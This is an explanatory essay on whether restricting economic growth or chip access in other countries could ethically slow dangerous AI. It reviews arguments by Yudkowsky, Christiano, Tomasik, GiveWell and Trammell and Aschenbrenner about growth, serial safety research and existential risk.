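# The ethics of restricting economic development in other countries to slow AI

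## What restricting development to slow AI would mean

Restricting economic development to slow artificial intelligence (AI) means holding back growth, industry or technology in another country so that dangerous AI systems arrive later. AI research depends on chips, electricity, investment and trained people, and a growing world economy supplies more of all of them. Some people who fear advanced AI have therefore wondered whether a slower-growing world would be safer, and whether that might extend to slower industrialisation in poor countries. Almost nobody has argued for deliberately causing either, but the question keeps coming up, partly because many people who worry about AI accept some of the premises that lead to it, and partly because governments already do something similar but much milder when they limit sales of advanced chips.

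Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time. To train one, a developer runs calculations for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. The developer then needs more chips to run the finished system for users. People in the field call this computing power compute. Paying for it takes capital that few companies can raise, and using it well takes researchers and engineers who are in short supply. Chips are probably the easiest of these inputs to control, because so few firms make them. In the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen counted fewer than fourteen companies that do most of the world's chip manufacturing, and cited a 2017 estimate of $20 billion for a single new factory.

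The case for slowing AI rests on its possible dangers and on the tendency of safety work to lag behind the technology. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe scenarios ranging from unprecedented abundance to human extinction after a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. They consider the odds of each scenario highly uncertain. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen explain that safety work tends to lag because everyone benefits when the risk falls, so no single company has enough incentive to pay for reducing it. They add that competition rewards firms that cut corners and that governments react slowly. They also report that many current and former employees of AI companies would prefer to move more cautiously but feel that other companies are racing ahead anyway.

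People who conclude that AI should slow down want researchers to have more time to learn to control it before it reaches a given level of capability. They hope to avert an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### Declining, refusing, obstructing

The verb "restrict" covers acts that most people would judge very differently. A rich country might decline to help a poorer one grow, for example by cancelling a grant for a power station. It might refuse trade or technology, usually through export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of listed goods or services to foreign buyers or require a licence for it. Or it might actively obstruct the other country's development by blockading its ports, sabotaging its factories or pressuring banks elsewhere not to lend to it. Gwern described a similar range of options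 for chip technology. A world authority that wanted to slow progress in hardware could withhold research subsidies, regulate the work, or oppose it with penalties ranging from financial to military.

These differences matter because many moral theories treat the duty not to harm others (a negative duty) as stricter than the duty to help them. On these theories, obstructing another country's development needs an extraordinary justification, while declining to help it develop is at worst ungenerous.

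Refusing to trade is harder to classify. A company that will not sell its own product withholds something that belongs to it. A government that forbids every company on its territory to sell blocks deals that both buyer and seller want, and if those companies are the only suppliers in the world, the buyer is about as badly off as under a blockade. If the government also presses its allies to refuse, the policy is very close to obstruction. The moral weight of a refusal therefore depends a good deal on what alternatives it leaves the other country.

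### Whole economies or chips, poorer countries or rivals

A broad restriction deliberately slows a country's whole economy or its industrialisation. A narrow restriction limits only the inputs specific to advanced AI, chiefly chips and large-scale computing. Broad restrictions affect AI indirectly. Slower growth means fewer engineers, less demand for computing and less investment, which eventually slows research somewhere, but it also affects clinics, schools and food supplies. Narrow restrictions act on AI much more directly but still have side effects. Gwern expected that any serious restraint on chip progress would keep computing expensive for buyers, including those in the developing world.

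It also matters whose development is restricted. "Poorer countries" here means those that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income, which excludes China, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Poorer countries have almost no frontier AI of their own, so restricting their development could delay frontier AI only indirectly, through the people, materials and customers they supply to the countries that develop it.

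China is a different sort of target because Chinese companies build advanced AI systems themselves. The wish to delay AI is easily confused here with the wish to stay ahead, and the two aims can conflict. If the leading country slows its rival by three years but keeps developing AI at full speed, it improves its own position, but the world's most capable AI arrives on the same date as before. The world gains time only if the leader slows down too, perhaps because it no longer fears being overtaken. Export controls on advanced chips are the closest thing to a real policy of restricting other countries' AI, and they belong mostly to this rivalry. The governments that impose them justify them chiefly on grounds of national security, rather than as a way to delay AI generally for the sake of safety.

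### Where the question came from

Gwern's essay, written in the early 2010s and later expanded, is among the first sustained treatments of slowing the inputs to AI. It started from a narrower worry than the present one. Some people expected that engineers would one day run copies of human brains as software, and considered this more dangerous than AI written from scratch. Brain copies would need far more computing power, so slower chip progress might change which came first. Gwern mainly asked whether such a slowdown was feasible. On whether it would be right, Gwern wrote bluntly that "Poverty kills", that any delay in economic growth kills too, and that justifying the policy would take a very solid case, which Gwern could not make.

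In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to write about AI as a threat to human survival, asked on the forum LessWrong whether slower economic growth would improve the world's chance of building safe AI before somebody built unsafe AI. He leaned towards yes, because he thought safety research was harder to speed up with extra money and people. He was writing about the developed world, not poor countries, and half-jokingly imagined it stagnating like Spain, which was then deep in recession.

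Yudkowsky also added that he was not recommending an attempt to slow world growth. He thought that trying would probably have very little effect and that many of the ways to try were risky. He was asking whether a good person should take or pass up chances to help growth when they arose. His question was therefore about the mildest of the acts above, declining to help, and it covered the whole world. One reader replied at the time that growth in the poorest countries was good in any case, because those countries contributed almost nothing to research.

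A few months later, Tomasik brought poor countries into the discussion by name in the essay *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. The Center on Long-Term Risk dates the essay to October 2013 and its last update to December 2015. Tomasik noted that development in the Third World could add contestants to technological arms races, making agreement harder, but could also bring democracy, peace and more willingness to join global institutions. "The upshot is unclear," Tomasik wrote, and did not propose holding anyone back.

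Discussion of the subject has since spread beyond internet forums. In May 2026 the Australian minister Andrew Leigh devoted part of a lecture to the relationship between economic growth and existential risk (Australian Treasury, 2026).

### Does fighting poverty hasten AI?

If growth brings AI closer, then a charity that prevents malaria might too, since the people it saves will work, buy things and perhaps become engineers. Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, have raised this worry several times. Their two favourite causes have long been reducing global poverty and preventing threats to human survival, so it would be awkward for them if work on the first undermined work on the second.

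People on the movement's forum who have raised the concern that helping poor countries could speed up AI have mostly played it down. One contributor, who listed reasons why saving lives might conceivably turn out badly in the long run, stressed that these were very uncertain and guessed that the effect was fairly small either way. Another argued that growth in Burundi, for example, would barely add to the world total and was unlikely to speed up AI any time soon. A third argued that generous aid should, if anything, slow frontier AI slightly, because it leaves rich countries with less to spend on advanced technology. That argument may overstate the effect, since aid budgets are small and AI companies would hardly notice the missing money. But it shows that a link between growth and AI, even if real, need not count against helping the poor.

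The contributor who wrote about Burundi also suggested supporting growth in poor countries and offsetting any small added risk by spending separately on safety. Berger and Oehlsen describe a similar approach in their organisation's grants to improve how science works, which might also speed up dangerous biology. The organisation directs about 20% of that portfolio to work that should make biological disasters less likely, and believes this is enough for the portfolio as a whole to reduce the danger.

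That organisation, Open Philanthropy, grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, now calls itself Coefficient Giving, and is a major funder of AI safety. If the worry about poverty had persuaded any funder, one would expect to see it there. Its early post *Empowerment and catastrophic risk* found no strong case that slower development would be safer. *As aid shrinks, top philanthropies test new ways to spur economic growth* (Cheney, October 2025) reported on the funder's efforts, announced a year earlier, to accelerate growth in low- and middle-income countries. The more recent concern is the reverse, that AI will affect development. A Coefficient Giving post argues that AI will speed up the leading economies first and that countries like Mali will probably fall further behind, at least for a time.

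Longtermism gives great weight to the interests of the vast numbers of people who may live in the future. In *Longtermism*, the economist Naudé (2022) called it a threat to Africa's development. His main practical objection was that its adherents would divert money from aid. He also complained that they wanted more money spent on building an AI that people could control, but he did not accuse them of wanting African economies to stagnate so that AI would come later.

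### The positions and what divides them

There are four main positions in this debate. The first is that slower growth buys time for AI safety. Yudkowsky leaned towards thinking slower growth would be good news, but did not propose it as a policy. The second, defended in Open Philanthropy's post, is roughly the opposite. It holds that growth makes catastrophe less likely, because richer societies respond sooner to new dangers and so spend less time with a high hazard rate (the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet). The third is to restrict chips without restricting economic development. The fourth is an objection from global justice, that holding poorer countries back is wrong even if it would delay AI. This objection rests partly on the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986 and which entitles every person and people to take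 part in and benefit from development.

Differential technological development, an idea associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a somewhat different approach. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of slowing everything. Someone who thinks this can work has much less reason to care about the overall rate of growth.

The first two positions disagree about whether delay lowers the total danger at all. Open Philanthropy accepted that slower development could be safer where people had identified a risk in advance and had a promising plan that needed time, but it knew of no compelling example. Yudkowsky thought, in effect, that AI was such a case.

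GiveWell's 2015 post *Differential technological development* made a rough estimate of how delaying AI would affect the risk of human extinction. It used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, where the median participant gave a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, with 5 percentage points of that from AI. Spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, the other 14 points come to about 0.16 points a year. The post assumed that safe advanced AI would eliminate those other dangers, so each year of delay would add a year of exposure to them. If twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%, each year of research would reduce it by 0.125 points. That is less than the 0.16 points added by a year of delay, so delay would do slightly more harm than good.

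A small change in the risk estimates would reverse that answer. On the same assumptions, delay does more good than harm once AI poses about half as much risk as all other sources combined. In a comment on the post, Tomasik estimated that AI poses close to ten times as much risk as the rest. The post expresses little confidence in the survey figures and concludes only that the net effect is unclear.

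Even if slowing AI is worthwhile, the case for a restriction depends on how much delay it would produce. Restricting poorer countries might produce almost none, because they have so little frontier AI to slow. A restriction would also lead to deaths. Some would occur in the restricted country because it would stay poor for longer, and others would occur around the world because of the delay itself. A writer for the blog Planned Obsolescence, who still wanted AI to move a lot slower, conceded that about 150,000 people die every day and that sufficiently advanced technology could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths.

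People who agree on all these quantities can still disagree about whether it is permissible to impose such losses on people who did not build the AI and never agreed to accept losses to delay it. A restriction also has to remain effective. A country that finds other suppliers or builds its own industry in response may suffer the harm for a few years and then develop as it would have anyway, with less reason than before to cooperate on safety.

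## The argument that slower growth buys time for AI safety

The fullest case for welcoming slower growth is still Yudkowsky's (2013) LessWrong post, *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* FAI stands for friendly AI, his term for AI whose goals are good for people. He grew up believing that economic growth accounts for much of human wellbeing, and he still thought this was a good rule for a future of ordinary technological progress. He made an exception because he expected the long-run future to depend mainly on whether someone built friendly AI before someone else built unfriendly AI.

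### A race that growth might tilt

The argument starts from a race between researchers trying to make a very capable AI safe and a much larger number making AI more capable. A great deal depends on who finishes first. Yudkowsky thought safety required a series of mathematical insights that had to be reached in order, because each built on the one before. The most important was a theory of how an AI could repeatedly improve itself without losing its original goals. He thought capability researchers could divide their work among more people, because they could cobble a system together from many separately developed pieces. He also expected them to gain more from computing power.

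A growing economy supplies both people and computing power. If capability research makes better use of them than safety research does, faster growth speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI more than it speeds up progress on safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer worlds in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 rather than 2035. He also anticipated the objection that growth produces more money and more geniuses for safety research. Growth does produce these, but it also produces them for the rest of AI research.

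He did not think that poverty makes people wiser. In the discussion afterwards, he suggested imagining that the world had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003, and asking whether it would then have been better or worse placed to build safe AI.

*A note about differential technological development*, a later LessWrong post, uses a small model to show why serial work (work that has to happen in sequence) matters. Suppose making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces of five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four problems that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. Even if different people tackle all four at once, safety takes at least 25 years. If advanced AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is disastrous, even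 if it also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

This model can also include capability research. Suppose that building advanced AI takes 6,000 person-years and that researchers can divide the work however they like. With 200 researchers it takes 30 years, so the safety researchers finish five years before advanced AI is built. If faster growth gives both fields 50% more researchers, the 300 capability researchers finish in 20 years. The safety researchers still need 25, because adding people cannot shorten the four long problems.

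Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, offered a different calculation in reply to Yudkowsky. He supposed that unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and that the world does ten units a year on unsafe AI and one on safe AI. Without growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. In both cases, safety researchers have done just 100 of their 2,000 units by then, so growth doesn't change how far they get. Slower growth does allow more years in which something else might improve the odds. Yudkowsky thought the effective altruism movement might do so, and he believed it was growing faster than the economy.

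Another commenter observed that slowing everything in proportion only postpones the same outcome. This seems right, so the argument works only if something that helps safety does not slow down with the economy. This could be a chain of reasoning that takes 25 years at any level of wealth, or a social movement whose growth does not depend on the economy.

### Whether growth makes research more parallel

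Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thought Yudkowsky had the effect of growth backwards. If the population stays about the same, economic growth means each person gets more done. A researcher covers more of a problem before retiring and handing it to someone who has to learn the subject from scratch. Work in each field therefore becomes less parallel, which helps the fields that parallelise badly. In the example above, if growth raises everybody's output by half instead of adding people, the 25-year safety problems take just under 17 years and capability research takes 20, so safety still finishes first by the same proportion.

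Paul Christiano, who later became a well-known AI safety researcher, agreed with her. He told Yudkowsky that this particular effect of growth should be good for safety if you accepted all the other steps.

The objection works only if growth speeds up thinking as well as production. A richer society gives mathematicians better software and fewer chores, but doubling national income is unlikely to halve the time needed to find a proof. Yudkowsky's version of the argument, however, depends on growth drawing more people into AI, and Christiano expected that effect to be small. The truth could easily lie between the two, in which case growth would affect the race only slightly, and in an uncertain direction.

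Others doubted that safety research was unusually serial. One commenter thought chip progress was a better example of a serial process, since the industry already had so much money that more would hardly speed it up. Another suspected that people are biased toward seeing their own work as a long chain of insights and other people's work as something a bigger team could do faster.

### Christiano's five premises

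Christiano's main complaint was that the effect was too small to matter. He broke Yudkowsky's argument into five claims:

- The future depends mostly on whether friendly or unfriendly AI comes first.
- This will happen quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
- The outcome turns mainly on having the right theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable.
- What makes that theory hard to develop, compared with unfriendly AI, is its serial depth.
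- An extra 1% of economic activity this year would noticeably change how parallel AI research is.

He would not give any of these more than an even chance, and he put the probability of all five at less than 1%. (Five independent claims at exactly even odds would come to about 3%.)

Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Before the first moon landing, a sceptic could have listed many supposedly necessary steps, some of which would have turned out to be unnecessary. He thought the second claim was irrelevant, since a longer wait would not remove the need for serial work. He treated the third and fourth as a single claim and gave it odds of between 2:1 and 4:1. He gave the first claim odds of between 5:1 and 10:1, and the fifth at least 10:1. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives a combined probability of roughly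 a half to two thirds.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both took the danger seriously, and they disagreed this much largely because they expected AI to develop differently. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that one system would improve itself so quickly that it left everything else behind, in which case the outcome would depend on how far safety theory had advanced by then. Christiano thought such an abrupt change was unlikely. Even if it happened, he expected a better educated and more peaceful world to handle it better, for example because someone would be more likely to notice a problem and delay switching the system on. He also argued that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do more than it speeds up wars and accidents, so a faster-growing world should suffer fewer of them before reaching any given technology. Economists have since explored a similar idea in formal models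 of growth and catastrophe.

Neither persuaded the other, though Yudkowsky said the debate made him question a conclusion he had thought obvious. Christiano's view changed little. *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, a 2020 LessWrong page, quotes an interview in which he said that speeding up all AI research, on both safety and capability, would have roughly no net effect in the long term.

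### Slower growth need not mean slower AI

The argument assumes that AI research slows down when the economy does. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2013 debate, pointed out that progress in AI may be only loosely tied to overall economic growth. Tomasik, who reports Shulman's point, adds that slower growth would speed up AI if it led to wars and the wars led to an AI arms race.

A commenter called Kawoomba gave the example of a cold war between the United States and China, which would slow the world economy but greatly speed up research on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Kawoomba added that research, especially foundational research, is such a small part of world output that almost anything can affect it more than growth does. Yudkowsky agreed with this second point.

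The cause of a slowdown therefore matters more than its size. A recession that leaves governments short of money might make them spend less on weapons. Tomasik mentions a suggestion that economic trouble could make Russia more open to disarmament agreements, because it would struggle to pay for its arsenal. But he also notes that a government with a tight budget might keep the new technology and cut the work on its risks. A deliberate restriction looks worse than a recession because the restricted country would know who had imposed it, which could easily start a rivalry in which governments spend heavily on military research.

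### More countries in the race

Tomasik also made a broader case for slow growth that does not depend on serial insights. He granted that richer societies are probably more thoughtful and peaceful, but argued that what matters is how wise people are when they reach a given level of technology. If people in the Middle Ages had raced through science until they were about to build general AI, their institutions would have improved along the way. But they would have missed centuries of moral and political experience, and would probably have made worse decisions than people today. He compared societies to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

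He admitted that the comparison might be misleading, since conditions could be unusually good now and a longer wait might end in another cold war. The argument also depends on what determines when AI arrives. Slower growth leaves more time for wisdom to accumulate if AI arrives when the world economy reaches a certain size. But if AI arrives after a certain total amount of production over all of history, a stagnant world would also develop it, and might have learned less by then.

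Poorer countries matter to this argument because they could become competitors in AI. An agreement to slow down AI works only if every country that could build dangerous systems joins it and keeps to it. Each extra country is one more government to persuade and inspect, and any of them could restart the race by cheating. Tomasik compared AI to nuclear weapons, which many African countries are probably too poor to pursue, but which slightly richer countries such as India, Pakistan and Iran can. If the same holds for AI, slower growth in poorer countries would leave fewer governments that need to agree.

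An agreement could be less likely to hold when more countries are party to it. Suppose that each country has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is 81% with two countries, 59% with five, and 35% with ten. This is a better reason to worry about growth in poorer countries than the argument from research, because it applies even if those countries contribute little to AI now.

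Even so, the argument has serious weaknesses, one of which is timing. A country whose income per person is $2,000 and grows by 6% a year needs about 33 years to reach $14,000, roughly where the World Bank's high-income category begins. At 4% it needs about 50. Slowing such a country down changes the number of competitors only if governments are still struggling to control frontier AI several decades from now. A large country could join sooner, because its government can concentrate resources before its population is rich. India, for example, was very poor when it tested its first nuclear device in 1974. But that also makes slower growth an unreliable way to keep a large country out.

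Tomasik thought development might also bring democracy, peace and global cooperation, which would make each country more likely to keep an agreement. Ten countries that are each 98% reliable will all comply about 82% of the time, slightly more often than two countries that are each 90% reliable. A modest gain in reliability could therefore offset a fivefold increase in the number of parties. Nobody knows the real figures, and Tomasik's conclusion that the overall effect is unclear seems about right. He added that even if growth turned out to be good on balance, promoting it would rarely be the best use of an altruist's money, since so many people already do.

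The commenters who discussed poor countries under Yudkowsky's post mostly wanted them to grow. One argued that the poorest countries contribute almost nothing to research, and thought their economies were fairly self-contained, so growth there would not spill over into AI elsewhere. Another pointed out that growth shortens the period in which a country has high birth rates, and feared that desperate people in a crowded world might support reckless decisions about AI for nationalistic reasons. A third expected slow growth to radicalise politics for as long as billions of people remained very poor. One reader disagreed, and thought that wider access to decent food, computers and free time would make all kinds of innovation more likely, including dangerous ones.

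### The premises in 2026

In 2013 very few people worked on AI safety, and Yudkowsky could write as though the result might depend on how many years he and his colleagues had left. Safety research is now a large field with teams at the leading AI companies. In a reply to *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, a commenter called owencb guessed that many more people would join the field before advanced AI arrived, so what mattered was how strongly safety research and AI research each responded to economic growth. He leaned towards thinking that safety responded more, because AI attracts investors by making money fairly quickly, while safety is something of a luxury, and people spend a larger share of their income on luxuries as they get richer.

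Much of today's safety work is also easier to divide than the mathematics Yudkowsky had in mind. According to *A note about differential technological development*, studies of how existing systems behave are largely parallel, because many people can make observations at once. Theory is more serial, and in the worst case it needs a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the ideas. The post maintains that a lot of this theoretical work is probably still necessary. One reader found that persuasive only if safety requires a complete theory. If a less rigorous craft is good enough for the systems of the day, and those systems help people develop the craft needed for their successors, a shortage of serial time is much less worrying.

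Capability research can be parallelised only up to a point. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that a second research team helps only if it does something different from the first, since a second copy of the same discovery is nearly worthless. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Training an AI system consists partly of calculations that depend on previous calculations, so although more chips allow more experiments to run at once, shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. But Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than difficulty in dividing up the work. To that extent, Yudkowsky was right that more resources mean faster progress in capability.

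AI agents now do part of the research in both AI capability and safety. Trammell expects them to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything that earlier copies knew and can share results without years of training. This could help safety as much as capability, but safety researchers often lack the kind of score that capability researchers usually use to check whether a change has worked, so their work is harder to automate. Capability may well gain more from the extra labour, as Yudkowsky expected, although this would be due more to better feedback than to long chains of insight.

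That extra labour comes from chips and better algorithms, which depend much less on general economic growth than the supply of human researchers did. A worldwide slump would probably still slow AI by making investors more cautious, but slower growth in a poor country would hardly affect the supply of AI labour. Even in 2013, Yudkowsky recalled his relief on realising that individual processors had stopped getting faster at the old rate, and he was far more confident that this was good news than that the recession was.

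## The argument that growth makes catastrophe less likely

Stagnation may be dangerous, though the case for slowing down usually assumes it is safe. If technologies that could end the world already exist, every year spent with them adds some danger, and further progress may be the way to end that danger. Using economic models, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the rate of technological growth that minimises the total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth lets a society consume more and also makes it safer.

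Trammell and Aschenbrenner reached this position over several years. Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) alone and summed up its message as "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". A joint version with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), rebuilt the model and added more caveats. The December 2025 version allows more explicitly for the possibility that growth is too fast.

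### Less time at each dangerous stage

The model adds up the hazard rate over the whole future to get the cumulative hazard. The chance that humanity survives is exp(−cumulative hazard). This chance falls exponentially as the cumulative hazard rises because each year's danger applies only if humanity has survived all the earlier years.

Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year. If the dangerous stage lasts 100 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82%. If the world develops half as fast, the stage lasts 200 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.4 and the chance of survival is 67%.

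Faster progress can improve the odds of survival even when the next stage of development is more dangerous. If the world faces a 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe for a century, 0.5% for the next century, and none after that, its chance of survival is about 50%. Shortening the first stage to 50 years raises that chance to about 55%. People alive at the time would see the annual risk more than double half a century early, and might reasonably think that faster progress had been a mistake.

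The argument works only if growth eventually lowers the hazard enough that a catastrophe might never happen. Otherwise, one happens sooner or later, however fast the economy grows. Permanent stagnation also guarantees a catastrophe, because it keeps the hazard above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

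### Why the danger might rise and then fall

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the first reason to expect a safer future is that societies should be willing to give up more for safety as they get richer. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person, who also has a more comfortable life to lose. Economists have suggested that pollution follows a similar path, getting worse as a poor country industrialises and better once its people can afford to make it a priority. They call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

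In the 2024 version, technology determines how much people could consume, and an imaginary planner decides what share of that they do consume. People give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning risky methods of production. In the simulation, the hazard is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the share consumed. Doubling technology therefore doubles the hazard if the share consumed stays the same, while giving up 10% of consumption cuts the hazard by 19%. If technology doubles and consumption stays the same, the share consumed halves and so does the hazard. Growth in the simulation can therefore always lower the hazard, provided that people give up enough of the extra consumption for safety.

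Whether people give up enough consumption to reduce the hazard depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of another dollar halves if γ is 1, and falls by almost two thirds if γ is 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that in their model humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1, because at lower values the hazard never falls fast enough. They use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

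Their simulation begins in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and assumes technology grows by 2% a year. They chose the other numbers so that the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around the middle of this century. In the simulation, the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year setback would lower it by about 0.6 points.

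That is a fairly small penalty for a decade's delay. With these numbers, the hazard eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, so it would take some 170 years to halve. When Aschenbrenner posted his first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader, Issa Rice, asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when people worried about AI mostly talked about the next 20 to 100. Another reader, Alex HT, answered that different numbers would shorten the timescale, but accepted that if AI determines humanity's fate within 50 to 100 years, the later benefits of growth may never arrive.

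### Risk from having a technology and risk from developing it

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, which comes from being at a certain level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from moving to a new one. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk, since they could cause a war in any year they exist. An experiment that might go disastrously wrong is a transition risk. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, meaning a technology that destroys whoever discovers it. Drawing faster means that any black ball comes out sooner, but it doesn't make the urn more likely to contain one.

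AI probably carries both kinds of risk. If anyone can use a capable system to design a weapon or attack a power grid, the danger lasts as long as such systems exist. But the main fear in this debate is that a developer will build a system that nobody can control. If the first systems powerful enough to pose that danger turn out well, much of it may be over, so it looks more like a transition risk.

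A faster transition can raise or lower transition risk, depending on how much the annual hazard rises. A 20-year transition with a hazard of 1% a year gives an 82% chance of survival. Suppose the world completes it in ten years instead. If each step carries a fixed risk, the annual hazard doubles and the chance of survival stays at 82%. If the hazard rises only to 1.5%, the chance improves to 86%. If hurrying makes each step more dangerous and the hazard quadruples, it drops to 67%. Yudkowsky's race is an example of the last case, because hurrying leaves safety researchers less time.

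In the 2024 version, acceleration is more likely to help if policy responds well. When several dangerous experiments happen at once, society has more reason to take precautions, and one precaution may cover them all. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases protects people from any number of biology laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model overemphasises how far precautions can be shared, and that it is far from a thorough study of transition risk.

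The 2025 version is clearer about the danger of growing too fast. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes a passage about a hazard rate that is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that each additional experiment at a given time adds more danger than the one before. Faster growth then increases transition risk, which is a reason to slow down, but state risk is still a reason to hurry. The safest growth rate may therefore be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

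Suppose, for illustration, that existing technologies carry a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe at any speed of development, that developing new ones at today's speed adds 0.4 percentage points, and that doubling the speed quadruples this added risk. Suppose also that the world needs a century to reach safety at today's speed.

| Speed of progress | Years to safety | Hazard per year | Chance of survival |
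|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 50 | 1.7% | 43% |
| Today's | 100 | 0.5% | 61% |
| Half | 200 | 0.2% | 67% |
| A quarter | 400 | 0.125% | 61% |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 0.104% | 35% |

In this example, the world would be safest at half of today's speed, but a quarter of today's speed would be no safer than the current pace. If developing new technologies added only 0.1% risk a year, today's speed would already be the safest. 2PM took the paper to show that people outrun risk, but the quoted passage doesn't support the claim that faster is always safer. It leaves open whether the world is currently moving faster or slower than the safest speed.

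The argument depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be if progress stopped. Rice raised this in leopold's thread, starting from Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* of about a 19% chance that human activity causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years, with most of the risk coming from technologies that don't exist yet. Rice left out advanced AI and unforeseen dangers, reduced the share from engineered pandemics, and estimated the remaining risk at between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell agreed that the early model had left out "experiments that might go wrong". Supposing for illustration that the current hazard is 1% a century, he guessed that most of it comes from things like existing nuclear weapons and climate instability, so stopping growth might reduce it only to about 0.8%.

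But if the background hazard is that low, a temporary slowdown reduces the chance of survival only slightly. At 1% a century, twenty years without growth would add about 0.2 percentage points of risk. At the simulation's 0.1% a year, it would add about 2 points, and at the rate in GiveWell's rough calculation, about 3. If people used those twenty years to cut the risk from AI by five points, the delay would be worthwhile at any of these rates. The model is therefore a strong argument against permanent stagnation, but a much weaker one against a limited delay that people use well.

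### When safety improves only with time

The main result also assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Ord imagines a similar case in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, where the entire "internal clock of civilisation" moves forward by a year. Real accelerations are usually more uneven. One country's boom might add a lot of computing power without adding much wisdom about how to use it.

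Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample. They let technology grow as (1 + t)^k, where t is time and a larger k means faster growth. They multiply this by a safety factor, (1 + t)^−2, which reduces the danger over time but doesn't depend on technology. The factor could represent institutions that mature at their own pace.

Scaling their formula down by a factor of ten gives a hazard of 0.1(1 + t)^(k−2). If t counts decades, the hazard starts at 10% a decade. For k below 1, the cumulative hazard over all time is 0.1/(1 − k), so the chance of surviving forever is 82% when k is 0.5 and 61% when k is 0.8. When k is 1 or more, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. Faster technology always makes things worse here, which is the opposite of the main result.

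The chance of survival falls towards zero gradually. When k is exactly 1, the hazard still falls every decade, but not quickly enough to prevent this. Humanity then has a 63% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 32% chance of lasting a million. Over the first thousand years, the slower paths have higher chances of survival, about 84% when k is 0.5 and 74% when k is 0.8.

Yudkowsky's argument has much the same structure, with slow, sequential safety research in place of the safety factor. The model therefore makes the disagreement more precise without refuting him, since both sides can accept the mathematics and still disagree about how much growth speeds up whatever keeps people safe.

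Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that policy should respond. If technology becomes more dangerous, a sensible planner tightens the rules, and a richer society will tolerate tighter ones. They conclude that slowing technology lowers the total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of these tighter rules. They also say that their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth helps in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

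### Governments that compete

Carl Shulman thinks that policy failure is nearly the whole problem. In a comment quoted in leopold's thread, he objected that the model treats safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity about how to trade consumption against danger. Such a world would have no nuclear weapons, because nobody would vote to spend money on the means of destroying everybody. It would have prepared for COVID-19 after the outbreak of SARS, which was caused by a related virus. Its AI companies would face no pressure to take risks to stay ahead.

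Real governments represent only part of the world, so they suffer only part of the harm from a global disaster, while losing to a rival would hurt them directly. Shulman argued that fear of conquest can lead them to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. If so, growth may fund the arms race as much as it funds precautions. One participant in the discussion thought it mattered more that people alive today care too little about future generations. Shulman replied that caring more about the future can also make rivals more determined to control it.

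Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in the 2024 version that policy may be far from optimal, citing work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley. They treat this as a reason for more research on how policy goes wrong. For AI, the problem seems more serious than that, because several companies and at least two governments are competing to build the technology, and each can see that it would lose something by pausing.

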